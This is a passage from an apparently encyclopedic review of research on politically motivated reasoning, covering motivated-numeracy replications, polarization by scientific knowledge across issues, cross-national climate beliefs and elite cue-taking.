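On gun control, the result tended in the opposite direction. Congenial answers had a 19-point advantage among people in the lower half of numeracy scores and only a 2-point advantage among the rest, as the deficit account predicts. The corresponding interaction had a p-value of 0.089, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Only taxation showed a pattern like the original, and that was not statistically significant either.

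With five topics, only about 470 people can have seen the gun control table, somewhat fewer than in the original experiment. The study is therefore much stronger evidence against a general effect than against one specific to guns. Kahan's theory is about contested issues in general, and both parties cared about the five topics, so the study is evidence against it even if gun control was special in 2013 and had changed by 2022.

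### Identity or prior belief

Even if the original result had replicated perfectly, it might not show that people were protecting an identity. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2021), in *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning*, point out that political identity is correlated with prior belief. A liberal Democrat belongs to a group that favours gun control, and probably also believed before the experiment that gun control reduces crime. The experimenters randomly assigned the table each person saw, but they couldn't randomly assign people's party or prior beliefs. A difference between liberals and conservatives could therefore come from either identity or prior belief.

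Prior belief can be a good reason to check a surprising answer. A diner who expects to pay $40 and gets a bill for $90 has reason to add it up again, even if someone else is paying. Similarly, someone with good evidence that handgun bans reduce crime should suspect a mistake when a quick look at a table suggests the opposite. If more numerate people give more weight to what they already believe, or have more evidence for it, that could explain the whole pattern in the 2013 data, even if they don't care what their friends think.

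The question was only which cities were more likely to see crime rise or fall, and the table answers that whatever the truth about gun control. Prior belief therefore can't make a wrong reading correct, but it can explain why people checked one table more carefully than the other.

Expectations may have affected the original results. Kahan and colleagues found, without having predicted it, that a person of average politics and numeracy was about 26 percentage points more likely to be right when crime rose after a ban than when it fell. They suggest that many people of all political outlooks expected the ban to be ineffective.

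A COVID-19 experiment gives a clearer example. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Maguire, Persson and colleagues, 2022) included a table on whether a dry cough was more common with COVID-19 than with flu, a question chosen for having no political side. Across versions of the table, 86 percent of people read it as showing that the cough was more common with COVID-19. When the numbers supported the opposite, 91 percent were wrong. On masks, lockdowns, vaccines and the drug hydroxychloroquine, Democrats and Republicans did about equally well, and numeracy did not change that. So people's expectations seem to have strongly affected how they read the tables, while their party did not. Maguire and colleagues call this explanation ad hoc because they had predicted a party difference.

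Yu and Opfer also analyzed numeracy together with people's prior attitudes instead of their politics, and found that more numerate people did read the tables more in line with what they already thought, on skin cream as well as on guns. If this is right, political identity can't be the main cause of the effect, because no party has a position on skin cream.

However, they hadn't planned this analysis, and the data are odd. On the skin cream problem, people were right 61 percent of the time when the table contradicted their attitude and only 37 percent when it agreed, the reverse of ordinary bias. More numerate people also did worse than less numerate people on two of the four versions, which suggests that something other than reasoning, perhaps careless answering, affected many responses. Stagnaro and colleagues tested for the same pattern in their better sample and found no sign that numerate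 people gave more weight to prior beliefs.

In reply to the general objection, Kahan argues that wanting to hold the group's view causes both the prior belief and the biased reading of new evidence, so the belief is not a separate explanation. This may be true for some people, but others may have formed the same belief from good evidence, and the table experiment gives no way to tell them apart.

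Researchers also disagree about what to measure. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) distinguishes specific attitudes, such as a view on gun control, from the broader identities and worldviews beneath them. Measuring identity can explain why the same people show bias on many topics, but it misclassifies a conservative who favours gun control. Measuring the attitude avoids that mistake but misses any cause the biases share. A later section covers the different experiments needed to separate motive from belief.

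### Motivation to reason

The other objection comes from Glüer-Pagin and Spectre (2024). In *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, they accept Kahan's explanation of who calculates and when, but question whether it describes motivated reasoning. They use Kahan's own definition, that people engaged in politically motivated reasoning unconsciously adjust the weight they give to evidence so that it fits their group's position, and look for such an adjustment at each step.

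When the first impression is unwelcome, a numerate person works out the proportions and gets the right answer, just as she would with the skin cream table. Her politics give her a reason to do the calculation but do not distort it. When the first impression is welcome, she relies on a shortcut that most people use on any table of this kind. She has failed to reason further, but she hasn't given any evidence the wrong weight. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre conclude that the explanation involves motivation to reason, and perhaps motivation not to reason, but no motivated reasoning.

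Glüer-Pagin and Spectre also find a gap in the explanation. Kahan and colleagues say that people with a welcome first impression stop because nothing threatens their identity. But the skin cream problem doesn't threaten anyone's identity either, and the most numerate people usually did the sum there, so the lack of a threat alone doesn't explain why they would stop on gun control. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre suggest that people may stop because they fear finding evidence against their side. Even so, anyone can decline to do a sum, so this wouldn't be a special skill of the numerate.

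If they are right, the 2013 result wouldn't have supported identity-protective cognition even if it had replicated. They don't claim to know that Kahan's explanation is true, but it only has to be possible for their argument to hold, because the same data could then arise without motivated reasoning.

How much this matters depends on how broadly we define motivated reasoning. A diner who adds up the bill only when it looks too high may do every sum correctly, but she will catch the mistakes that cost her money and miss the ones that save it. Over a year she will come to think that restaurants overcharge more often than they undercharge, even if they don't. Selective checking can distort beliefs even when each check is done correctly. It would count as motivated reasoning under the broader definition given earlier, which doesn't require anyone to give evidence the wrong weight. Glüer-Pagin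 and Spectre's objection is strongest against the idea that clever people use their skill to argue away evidence, since the experiment didn't test for that.

It also corrects a popular reading of the experiment, quoting the journalist Ezra Klein's summary: "The smarter the person is, the dumber politics can make them". In Kahan's estimates, numerate partisans did at least as well on every table as less numerate partisans on the same side. Politics only limited how much their numeracy helped them.

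If people get the wrong answer because they stop checking too early, rather than because they distort the evidence, a prompt to look again should help. Ballarini and Sloman asked participants to consider competing interpretations of the same data, and highly numerate people were more likely to correct themselves. The study had 66 students, so the result is only suggestive, but we would not expect it if numerate people were using their skill to defend the wrong answer.

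### A bias that does not grow with skill

The best-supported finding from these experiments is that people are somewhat better at reading data that suit their politics, whatever their numeracy. In the 2023 study, this advantage fell only from 9.3 to 8.1 points after Stagnaro and colleagues accounted for prior beliefs, which had a separate effect of about 6 points. This is some evidence that identity has an effect of its own, but it isn't conclusive, because a short survey question measures beliefs imperfectly and the part it misses can look like an effect of identity. Maguire and colleagues found no such bias on COVID-19, so it doesn't occur on every topic.

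The 9.3-point difference is also much smaller than the gaps of 25 and 45 points in the original estimates. The two studies are not strictly comparable, because Kahan and colleagues calculated their figures for people well to the left or right of average, while the 9.3 points describe a wider range of partisans. Still, the 11-point gain from a step up in numeracy appeared on both congenial and uncongenial tables, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people use their skill mainly to support their group's position.

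These results don't change the pattern in the climate surveys, but they make it less likely that the pattern arises because knowledgeable people misread evidence that goes against their side. Kahan's climate quiz also suggested that such people can often report unwelcome findings correctly. The division probably arises from something else, such as which sources they trust or which arguments they have heard.

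## Evolution, genetically modified food, vaccines and other issues

Climate change and gun control are among the most partisan subjects in American politics, so results from them may not apply to other issues. If scientific knowledge generally increased disagreement between groups, it should also do so on less partisan questions. Disagreement grows with knowledge on human evolution and the Big Bang, but not on genetically modified food.

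### Six issues in one survey

Drummond and Fischhoff used the 2006 and 2010 rounds of the General Social Survey, which questions a nationally representative sample of Americans. They chose six issues: human evolution, the Big Bang, government funding of stem cell research, concern about climate change, the risks and benefits of nanotechnology, and willingness to eat genetically modified food. Respondents placed themselves on a seven-point scale from extremely liberal to extremely conservative and described their religion as liberal, moderate or fundamentalist.

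The three measures of education were a person's highest qualification (general education), whether they had taken science in both high school and college (science education), and their score on a science literacy quiz, from 0 to 11. The table shows which measures were associated with a wider gap, counting only results that were statistically significant at the 0.01 level.

| Issue | People | Political gap wider with more | Religious gap wider with more |
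|---|---|---|---|
| Stem cell research | 985 | General education, science education, literacy | General education, literacy |
| Big Bang | 2,058 | General education, science education | General education, science education |
| Human evolution | 2,058 | General education, science education, literacy | General education, science education |
| Climate change | 141 | Science education, literacy | None |
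| Nanotechnology | 832 | None | None |
| Genetically modified food | 835 | None | None |

Sixteen of the 36 interactions passed, far more than chance would produce, and all were on the first four issues.

On stem cells, each interaction that passed the strict threshold accounted for only 1 or 2 percent of the variation that the other variables left unexplained. On climate change, the figures were 5 percent for science education and 10 percent for literacy. The climate figures probably overstate the true effects, because with 141 people an estimated effect has to be large to pass the threshold.

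In Drummond and Fischhoff's results on evolution, the ratio of a liberal's odds of accepting it to a conservative's was about three times as large among people who had taken science at both levels as among people who hadn't. (The odds are the chance that a person accepts evolution divided by the chance that they don't.) This figure comes from the interaction between politics and science education, which had an odds ratio of 0.764 for each step to the right on the political scale. A liberal and a conservative are four steps apart, and 0.764 to the fourth power is about 0.34, or roughly one third. A similar calculation for religious liberals and fundamentalists also gives a factor of about three.

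Combining the interactions with the average effect of literacy shows roughly how views varied with literacy within each political group. On evolution, liberals with high literacy were much more accepting than other liberals, while literacy made almost no difference among conservatives. On climate change, conservatives with high literacy were less concerned than other conservatives. The gap between liberals and conservatives widened with literacy on both issues, but more literate conservatives were further from the scientific view only on climate change.

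Religious fundamentalists viewed nanotechnology less favourably than religious liberals did, but this gap was no wider among the educated. Drummond and Fischhoff suggest that few people knew their religious group had a position, because the groups that had one hadn't publicised it. Polarization was also unrelated to how much people knew about nanotechnology.

Drummond and Fischhoff also found no sign that political or religious identity mattered less among people with more confidence in the scientific community. These people were, however, closer to the scientific position on every issue. On the Big Bang, evolution, nanotechnology and genetically modified food, each step up a three-point confidence scale was associated with odds of acceptance about 1.4 to 1.6 times as high.

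Some of the survey questions were poorly worded. The climate question required people to assume that the climate was changing and then say how concerned they were, so anyone who rejected the assumption had no good answer. The questions on evolution and the Big Bang did not separate what people believed from what they thought scientists believed. If educated people noticed these problems more often, the wording could have affected the size of the gaps.

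### Seventeen issues

In *Science Beliefs, Political Ideology, and Cognitive Sophistication*, Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres (2023) objected that researchers had drawn general conclusions from a few unusually divisive subjects. They asked two online samples, of 691 and 1,018 Americans, to rate 17 statements on subjects including climate change, vaccines, nuclear power, homeopathy and the heritability of IQ. A separate group had rated all 17 as politically divisive.

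They measured reasoning skill instead of science literacy for their main test. Their score combined puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem with questions about whether people should change their minds when the evidence changes. It also included a test of whether people saw deep meaning in randomly generated sentences such as "Imagination is inside exponential space–time events".

Party made a detectable difference on 11 of the 17 issues, but usually a small one. Political ideology correlated at 0.2 or higher with people's answers in both samples on only two issues, climate change and whether a person's sex can be ambiguous. The difference between parties varied with reasoning skill on 12 issues.

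Pennycook and colleagues do not count these 12 as successes for identity-protective cognition. They argue that the theory predicts greater skill will bring one party closer to the scientific position and take the other further from it. They found this in only three of 34 tests, for climate change, evolution and the Big Bang, all in the second sample. Across both parties, more skilled people were closer to what the researchers counted as the scientific position in 40 of 68 comparisons, and further from it in six.

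The acupuncture results show why they wanted a stricter test. In the first sample, people with stronger reasoning skills were more sceptical of acupuncture, but only among Democrats. In the second, this was true only among Republicans. The parties didn't disagree about acupuncture overall, so party loyalty would be an odd explanation for either interaction.

But the stricter test also excludes cases that need explaining. If skill correlates with accepting evolution among Democrats but not among Republicans, something may be cancelling its usual effect among Republicans. Pennycook and colleagues accept that political motives could do this, but they consider a zero correlation weak evidence for it because a zero correlation can have many causes.

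Their figures also fit Drummond and Fischhoff's results better than their conclusion suggests, because the party gap was consistently wider among more skilled people on the issues that most divided the parties. In the first sample, ideology had a correlation above 0.2 with answers on five issues: climate change, evolution, the Big Bang, the ambiguity of sex, and whether sexism explains the pay gap between men and women. On all five, the party gap was wider among more skilled people in both samples. None of the other 12 issues showed such a consistent pattern.

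The choice of issues can therefore make the pattern look general or rare. Four of Drummond and Fischhoff's six issues divided liberals from conservatives, so most of their list showed widening polarization. To balance climate and evolution, Pennycook and colleagues included many issues on which they expected conservatives to be closer to the science, but many of these turned out to be hardly partisan. Neither list is a random sample of scientific controversies, so we can't use either proportion to estimate how common the pattern is. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, in *Perceptions of Science in America*, used a 2014 Pew survey to compare three controversial issues, and party was strongly related to views on only one of them, climate change.

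Pennycook and colleagues also found that basic science knowledge was not associated with rejecting the scientific position on any issue. Across the 13 issues where the researchers expected conservatives to be closer to the science, taken together, knowledge was more strongly related to people's answers than party was. On the other four, party was the stronger predictor. They conclude that schools and governments should concentrate on science literacy and critical thinking. That is reasonable advice for an issue such as vaccine safety, but the correlations don't show that teaching would change anyone's mind.

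### Thinking about climate politically

Pennycook and colleagues then ran two experiments on climate change. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, their agreement with three arguments supporting the scientific view that humans are causing harmful warming and three opposing it. The researchers also told half of them to view the arguments "through a political lens". If skilled people use their skill to defend their party, this instruction should have widened the partisan gap most among them.

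The opposite happened. The table shows estimates from the second experiment, which had 911 participants. Each figure is the difference between participants' agreement with arguments that suited their party and their agreement with arguments that didn't.

| | No reasoning puzzles right | All puzzles right |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 6 points | 38 points |
| Political lens | 16 points | 21 points |

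Under ordinary instructions, the gap was much wider among people who did well on the puzzles. The political instruction made the least skilled more partisan and the most skilled less so. The first experiment, with 808 participants, gave similar but less clear results. In the second, Pennycook and colleagues also asked about an American energy law, and there the political instruction removed the association between skill and partisan disagreement.

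These results are hard to interpret because polarization increased with knowledge under ordinary instructions, but this pattern nearly disappeared when people had to think about politics. Skilled people may have noticed that the researchers were asking about bias and corrected for it. Or they may already have been thinking politically about climate change, so the instruction served only as a reminder to be careful. Pennycook and colleagues also suggest that the wide gap under ordinary instructions may come from skilled people's stronger prior beliefs.

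They also describe an earlier experiment by van der Linden and colleagues (2018) in which educated people were initially more polarized about climate change. After participants learned how widely scientists agree, both liberals and conservatives became more accepting, whatever their education. So at least some educated conservatives were willing to use the information.

### Vaccines before and after COVID-19

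Views on vaccines were already slightly partisan before the pandemic. Drummond and Fischhoff describe a 2015 study in which liberals were more likely than conservatives to trust scientists for information about vaccines, and the gap was wider among the educated. But the pattern looks different for belief that vaccines are safe, as distinct from trust in scientists.

In Pennycook and colleagues' samples, Democrats were slightly more likely than Republicans to think vaccines are safe. Better reasoners were more accepting of vaccines in both parties, with similar correlations of 0.37 for Democrats and 0.31 for Republicans in the first sample, and 0.46 and 0.48 in the second. This pattern fits the deficit account reasonably well.

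During the pandemic, vaccines became a partisan issue, and some populist parties in Europe questioned their safety. But Pennycook and colleagues cite American research in which better reasoners in both parties had fewer misperceptions about COVID-19, although Republicans had more overall. An issue can therefore become partisan without the better reasoners on one side moving away from expert opinion.

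Yilmaz and Ståhl (2025), in *Pro‐Science Beliefs*, asked 470 Americans, recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks, about the same 17 statements. Liberals were again more likely to think vaccines are safe. They were also more likely to think genetically modified food is safe, an issue on which Pennycook and colleagues had found almost no political difference. This could be an early sign of a new partisan divide, but a volunteer sample of this size can't establish a trend.

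Yilmaz and Ståhl also asked how much people valued basing their beliefs on evidence and logic. Conservatives who reasoned better tended to accept science more if they valued this highly, and less if they valued it little. That would help explain why reasoning skill affects people so differently, but when Yilmaz and Ståhl repeated the study with 512 people, the link between skill and acceptance of science no longer depended on how much people valued being rational.

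### Feeling informed and being informed

On some issues, the strongest opponents of the scientific consensus know the least but think they know the most. Light, Fernbach and colleagues (2022) tested this on seven issues, including vaccines, nuclear power and genetically modified food, in *Knowledge Overconfidence is Associated with Anti-Consensus Views on Controversial Scientific Issues*. According to Dolan (2022), in *Science opponents believe their knowledge ranks among the highest*, 3,249 American adults each gave a view on one issue, rated their own understanding of it, and then answered 34 true-or-false general science questions, such as whether all insects have eight legs. People further from the scientific consensus generally rated their understanding higher and scored lower.

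Some of the same researchers had earlier found that stronger opponents of genetically modified food in the United States thought they knew more about it but actually knew less. Stronger opponents in France and Germany also thought they knew more, but the drop in their actual knowledge was too small to be clear.

A high rating might only mean that a person felt strongly, so the team also let 1,173 people bet on scoring above average. Stronger opponents of the consensus tended to earn less, which suggests that they overestimated their knowledge. In July 2020, before a COVID-19 vaccine was available, the researchers asked another 501 people whether they would take one. The less willing people were, the better they thought they understood how a vaccine would work, but the worse they tended to do on questions about science and the virus.

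Swordfisk (2022) reports in *Overconfidence bolsters anti-scientific views, study finds* that the pattern did not appear for climate change, evolution or the Big Bang, three of the issues on which polarization grows with knowledge. Nick Light, who led the research, suggests that people who know their group feels strongly about an issue may not think much about their own knowledge of it. If so, ignorance is a better explanation for opposing genetically modified food than for rejecting climate science.

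The evidence on perceived knowledge is mixed, though. *Examining the Gap between Science and Public Opinion about Genetically Modified Food* reports that people who thought they knew more were more likely to accept that genetically modified food is safe, the opposite of what Light and colleagues found.

A British study may explain the difference. Fonseca, Pettitt and colleagues (2023), in *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults about genetics. Strong supporters and strong opponents both felt better informed than people in the middle, but only the supporters actually were. A scale that runs from "no opposition" to "extreme opposition" can hide this U-shape because it groups enthusiasts with indifferent people at one end. On such a scale, people who feel informed will tend to appear more accepting in a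 sample with many enthusiasts and more opposed in one with many committed opponents. However, the British survey had few opponents, with only 47 people in the most distrustful category.

### Must an issue first acquire a group meaning?

Kahan suggests, as do Drummond and Fischhoff in different terms, that greater knowledge goes with a wider gap between groups only once people link positions on an issue to particular groups. The next table compares the issues. Its numbers are the sizes of the correlations between people's party and their answers in Pennycook and colleagues' two samples.

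| Issue | Party gap | Among people with more knowledge or skill |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Large (0.45, 0.27) | Wider in both studies |
| Ambiguity of sex | Large (0.33, 0.31) | Wider |
| Sexism and the pay gap | Moderate (0.34, 0.13) | Wider |
| Human evolution | Moderate (0.28, 0.16), larger by religion | Wider in both studies |
| Big Bang | Moderate (0.25, 0.12), larger by religion | Wider in both studies |
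| Stem cell research | Present in the General Social Survey | Wider |
| Nuclear power | Small (0.09, 0.16) | Wider in one sample of two |
| Vaccine safety | Small (0.12, 0.18) | Both parties more accepting, by similar amounts |
| Genetically modified food | Almost none (0.03, 0.01) | Both parties more accepting |
| Acupuncture | Almost none (0.03, 0.04) | Inconsistent |
| Nanotechnology | None by politics, some by religion | No wider |

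The table fits the proposal well. The gap is consistently wider among people with more knowledge or skill on all six issues with the clearest divisions, and on none of the others. But some of this match is arithmetic. If two groups agree at low knowledge and differ by 2 points at high knowledge, and half of each group is at each level, the average gap is 1 point. A gap that widens with knowledge will usually produce an average gap too, so the average gap is poor evidence that the group meaning came first.

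A better test would measure group meaning separately from people's own opinions. The divisiveness ratings that Pennycook and colleagues collected beforehand come closest to this. They count against the proposal, because issues rated more divisive were not especially likely to show opposite slopes for the two parties. However, the ratings did not match well with where the parties disagreed. People may have been guessing what others thought without knowing their own party's position.

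An issue without a party gap may still have group meaning. Rekker (2025) argues in *A four-level model of political polarization over science* that the safety of genetically modified food is an unwelcome claim for the left, which tends to put health and the environment before economic growth. But people on the left also trust science more in general, which makes them more likely to accept the claim. These two influences could cancel out and leave no visible gap. Using data on 5,306 people in ten European countries, Rekker found that left and right were similarly prone to reject unwelcome claims once he accounted for their general trust in science.

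Religion complicates the proposal in another way. People's answers on evolution and the Big Bang were more closely related to their religiosity than to their party. A fundamentalist may reject evolution to protect their membership of a church, but may also sincerely believe that scripture is better evidence than fossils. Either motive would give the issue a group meaning, but only the first is identity-protective cognition.

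Misperceptions about COVID-19 differed by party but were less common among better reasoners in both parties, which suggests that a group meaning is not enough by itself to make polarization grow with expertise. It is harder to establish whether a group meaning is necessary using surveys taken at one time. Researchers would need to give people the same knowledge quiz and ask them the same question about an issue before and after party leaders took sides on it. If a group meaning is necessary, the gap between the parties should start to widen with knowledge only after leaders take sides.

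## Climate beliefs in other countries and among politicians

Most of the evidence on climate beliefs described so far comes from the United States, which is unusually divided on the subject. *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide* (2024), a study of 60 countries, found that belief in climate change averaged 80.7 out of 100 among the more liberal half of each country's participants and 74.2 among the more conservative half. The Conversation's *Pew's new global survey of climate attitudes finds promising trends* reports a much wider gap among Americans, with 87 percent of liberals and 28 percent of conservatives worried that climate change would harm them personally. The United States had the largest ideological gap of any country in that survey on all but one question.

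Outside the English-speaking countries, the gap between left and right in climate beliefs widens only slightly with education, if at all, and involvement in politics seems to matter more than schooling. If people everywhere used education to defend their group's position, the gap should widen with education wherever left and right disagree about the climate.

### Education on the left and on the right

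*Right-wing ideology reduces the effects of education on climate change beliefs* (Czarnek, Kossowska and Szwed, 2020) analysed three international surveys that together covered more than 60 countries. It compared countries by the Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income. In less developed countries, educated people on both the left and the right accepted climate science more than others did. In highly developed countries, educated people on both sides usually still accepted it more, but the relationship was weaker on the right.

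The table gives the interaction between education and right-wing identity for a country at an average level of development. A negative number means that education is less strongly associated with acceptance on the right.

| Question | Countries | People | Interaction | More negative in developed countries? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the climate changing? | 22 | 35,431 | −0.28 | Not reported |
| Do humans cause it? | 22 | 34,740 | −0.16 | Yes |
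| Do humans cause it? (another survey) | 25 | 3,703 | −0.06, not significant | Yes |
| How serious is it? | 45 | 42,960 | −0.01, not significant | Yes |
| Support for climate policies | 22 | 35,543 | −0.57 | Yes |

The interaction is largest for policy, which is not a question of fact. An educated conservative may accept that humans are warming the planet and still oppose a fuel tax, so the last row is weak evidence that educated people on the right reject the science.

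Czarnek and colleagues also compared countries by their carbon emissions per person. In high-emission countries, more educated people on the left saw climate change as more serious than less educated people on the left did, but education made no clear difference on the right. In low-emission countries, more educated people were more concerned on both the left and the right, and this link was slightly stronger on the right.

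Educated conservatives in the United States are no more accepting of climate change than other conservatives, or are even less accepting, but this pattern is rare elsewhere. Ellwood (2020) reports in *The link between education and support for climate change is weaker* that education made people on the right less accepting in only a few highly developed countries. In Science in Poland's *Education and political views*, Kossowska says that education affected people's climate views in Poland, while their politics hardly did.

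*Truth over identity?* (2022), which tested Kahan's theory on 44,378 people in 21 European countries, Russia and Israel, casts more doubt on whether the gap widens at all. More educated people were more likely to accept climate science whatever their politics, and polarization was not greatest among the highly educated. Cultural and political outlook together accounted for only 3.8 percent of the variation in climate beliefs, compared with 31 percent for Kahan's worldview scales in the United States. Some of this difference may come from measurement, because the European researchers had to use questions not designed to measure Kahan's worldviews.

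The two teams' disagreement is odd because *Truth over identity?* uses the same 2016 wave of the European Social Survey as three of the five rows in the table. Both teams found that education goes with acceptance on the left and on the right, and they differ only over whether the link is weaker on the right. With 35,000 people, even a very small interaction can be statistically significant. In Czarnek and colleagues' model of belief in human causes, all the predictors together, including age, education and politics, explain about 3 percent of the variation. The interaction accounts for only part of that, so it could easily appear or disappear depending on how researchers combine the questions.

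Two other comparisons suggest that the interaction between education and politics is real but concentrated in a few countries. In *Anomalous Anglophones?*, Smith and Mayer (2018) used a 2010 survey of 20 countries. Party and free-market ideology mattered most for climate attitudes in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, less in Western Europe and little in formerly communist countries. Education also changed the effect of politics most in the English-speaking countries. *Trust in climate scientists is associated with political ideology* covers 10,641 people in 26 countries. The left-right gap in trust was larger among the more educated, but the difference was small and uncertain.

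### Politicians and citizens

By studying politicians, researchers can compare how education and involvement in politics relate to polarization. In *Ideological polarization on anthropogenic climate change is stronger among politicians*, Kotz, Giese and colleagues (2026) surveyed 714 politicians and 18,281 citizens in Australia, Belgium, Czechia, Germany, Israel, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Norway. Participants placed themselves on a scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right) and rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that climate change is mostly due to human activity.

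With each step to the right, belief was 0.35 points lower among politicians but only 0.12 points lower among citizens. From one end of the scale to the other, the gap was about 3.5 points among politicians and 1.2 among citizens. The next table shows the estimates for people one standard deviation to the left and right of the average.

| Estimated belief (1 to 7) | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Gap |
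|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians | 6.21 | 4.53 | 1.68 |
| Citizens | 5.46 | 4.89 | 0.57 |

About two thirds of the extra polarization among politicians comes from the left, where politicians were 0.75 points more convinced than citizens. Kotz and colleagues emphasise the gap on the right, where politicians were 0.36 points less convinced than citizens, but that estimate is less certain.

Education did not widen the gap between left and right. The interaction between education and left-right position was close to zero (p = 0.529), with a standardized estimate of −0.01, while the corresponding estimate for being a politician was −0.18. Schooling therefore probably does not explain the politicians' polarization, even though 77 percent of them had a university degree, compared with 23 percent of the citizens. However, the survey data only showed whether people had a degree, and Kotz and colleagues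 acknowledge that such a crude measure could hide a small effect.

In Flanders 85 percent of the politicians took part and in Wallonia 69 percent, but elsewhere the rate was between 21 and 36 percent, so 319 of the 714 politicians are Belgian. Kotz and colleagues weighted the countries equally (with Flanders and Wallonia as separate units) to stop Belgium dominating the average, but as a result 19 politicians from Luxembourg count as much as 158 from Germany. Right-wing politicians were also somewhat less likely to take part in some countries. If the most sceptical of them declined, the true gap is wider than the estimate, and if the moderates did, it is narrower. Still, the slope was steeper among politicians than among citizens everywhere, including in Flanders, where non-response could have made little difference.

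The cause of the steeper slope is harder to identify because politicians differ from citizens in several ways. They know more about political issues, and Kotz and colleagues cite earlier research in which politicians held more accurate beliefs than citizens but were still strongly divided by party. Parties that oppose climate policy also tend to pick candidates who doubt the science, so their members of parliament can be more sceptical than their voters even if no member has changed their mind. Once elected, politicians depend on their party, voters and sometimes lobbyists, and many have publicly defended a position that would be embarrassing to abandon.

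Politicians may also say things they don't believe. A researcher was present while each politician answered, and an opponent of climate policy has an obvious reason to express doubt about the science behind it. The left-right scale may also mean different things to politicians and citizens. Citizens who don't think of themselves as left or right may pick a number near the middle whatever their views, which would flatten the citizens' slope.

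The result poses a problem for Kahan's argument that ordinary people suffer no consequences from being wrong about the climate. A legislator's beliefs can affect the climate, so if polarization came mainly from this lack of consequences, politicians should be less polarized than their voters. Kahan could reply that politicians also gain much more from conforming than voters do.

### Learning which position belongs to which side

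The elite-cue explanation comes mainly from the political scientist John Zaller, whose 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* set out the Receive-Accept-Sample model. People first receive political messages, and those who follow politics closely receive more of them. People then accept messages from leaders they trust and reject those they recognise as coming from the other side. When an interviewer asks for their opinion, they answer from whatever accepted messages come to mind.

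An invented example shows how this could make disagreement grow with knowledge. Suppose that 80 percent of attentive people and 20 percent of inattentive people learn and adopt their party leaders' view of climate change, and everyone else guesses, with even odds of accepting the science. While the leaders of both parties accept the science, so do 90 percent of attentive people and 60 percent of inattentive people in each party, and there is no gap between the parties. Then the leaders of one party start to reject it. In that party, acceptance falls to 10 percent among attentive people and 40 percent among inattentive people. The gap between the parties is now 80 points among attentive people but only 20 points among inattentive people. This difference arises even though nobody in the example needs to be good with numbers or afraid of losing friends.

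Zaller's *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (2012) looks back on this model and considers the rival explanation that informed people reason for themselves and reach different conclusions because their values differ. His best evidence against that explanation comes from the Vietnam War. Between 1964 and 1966, moderately informed liberals became more supportive of the war while highly informed liberals turned against it. Reasoning from shared liberal values doesn't easily explain this split, but the model does, because the pro-war message was prominent enough to reach both groups, while at first only the most attentive heard the new anti-war message.

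Zaller also points to opinions that go together without any logical connection. Among the best-informed quarter of American voters in a 2008 survey, 63 percent of those who wanted to pull out of Iraq supported government action on global warming, compared with 11 percent of those who wanted to stay. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call the budget deficit very important under President Bush, but Republicans were more likely to do so under President Obama. These gaps were widest among the well informed.

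Zaller now thinks that he overstated the power of leaders. Politicians often choose positions that they expect voters to like, so voters also influence leaders. Studies that followed the same people over time found that some well-informed voters who cared about abortion switched parties instead of changing their minds, whereas those who cared less tended to adopt their party's view. Zaller also cites evidence that partisans "parrot the party line, but do not vote it", so some of the polarization in surveys may be lip service.

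The strongest support on climate change comes from *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017). In the 1990s, before the American media presented global warming as a partisan issue, politically attentive conservatives were more likely than liberals to believe scientists about it. Following the news later became perhaps the strongest predictor of conservatives' scepticism. If attentive conservatives had been better at spotting a threat to their values, they should have been sceptical from the start. Tesler also found that the United States was the only country where political interest was associated with both more scepticism among conservatives and more belief among liberals.

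Europe's parties have since moved further apart on climate. *Understanding factual belief polarization* notes that many radical right parties took up climate scepticism after the Paris Agreement of 2015, and that two in the Netherlands questioned human-caused warming in their 2021 manifestos. Kenny and Fisher (2025), in *Europeans' climate consciousness*, compared surveys from 2016–17 and 2020–22 and found that climate attitudes in Western Europe had become more closely tied to politics. Caldwell, Cohen and Vivyan (2024), in *Long-run trends in partisan polarization of climate policy-relevant attitudes across countries*, found that supporters of the main parties had moved apart in English-speaking countries, while in Western Europe the gap widened mostly because of supporters of green and right-wing populist parties. This roughly fits the idea that voters follow their leaders, although parties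 may also have followed their voters.

### Cues or identity

*The Richer the Country, the Deeper the Climate Divide* (The Energy Mix, 2025) describes research on nearly 285,000 people in 54 countries, which found a wider ideological gap on climate in wealthier countries. The researchers suggest that education may equip people to defend their group's view, and also that educated people may know better what their party thinks. Both explanations predict that informed people will be furthest apart once a position is tied to a political side, so comparisons between countries seldom distinguish between the two explanations.

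The two accounts differ over which kind of knowledge should matter. If people take cues, the gap should widen with attention to politics, and reasoning skill should make little difference among equally attentive people. If they engage in identity-protective cognition, skill should widen the gap even among equally attentive people. The Dutch data come closest to testing this, although they measure education instead of skill and compare supporters and opponents of climate measures instead of parties. *Understanding factual belief polarization* reports that education and political interest each widened the gap when tested separately. When the researchers tested them together with trust, hostility towards opponents and social background, only political interest still clearly widened it. The estimated gap between the strongest supporters and opponents of climate measures was about 16 points wider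 (on a 100-point scale) among very interested people than among uninterested ones. For higher education the difference was about 5 points, which could be due to chance.

Kotz and colleagues' result also supports political involvement over schooling as an explanation, but it is not a clean test of cue-taking, because politicians themselves send the cues.

In the Dutch study, the gap was about 35 points wider among people who felt very cold towards their opponents than among those who felt fairly warm, a far larger difference than the one associated with political interest. A theory about loyalty predicts this more directly than a theory about attention does, although disagreement over the facts might also make people hostile.

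The accounts also predict different responses to evidence against one's own side. Someone who follows leaders because they seem trustworthy can still learn from a good argument, but someone protecting an identity should resist it, especially once a leader has taken the opposite position. *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* tested this with 48 messages on 24 American policy issues. Learning that Donald Trump or Joe Biden disagreed with a message moved their supporters' opinions, often by more than the message did. But it did not make those supporters less responsive to the message's arguments, which fits cue-taking better than identity protection.

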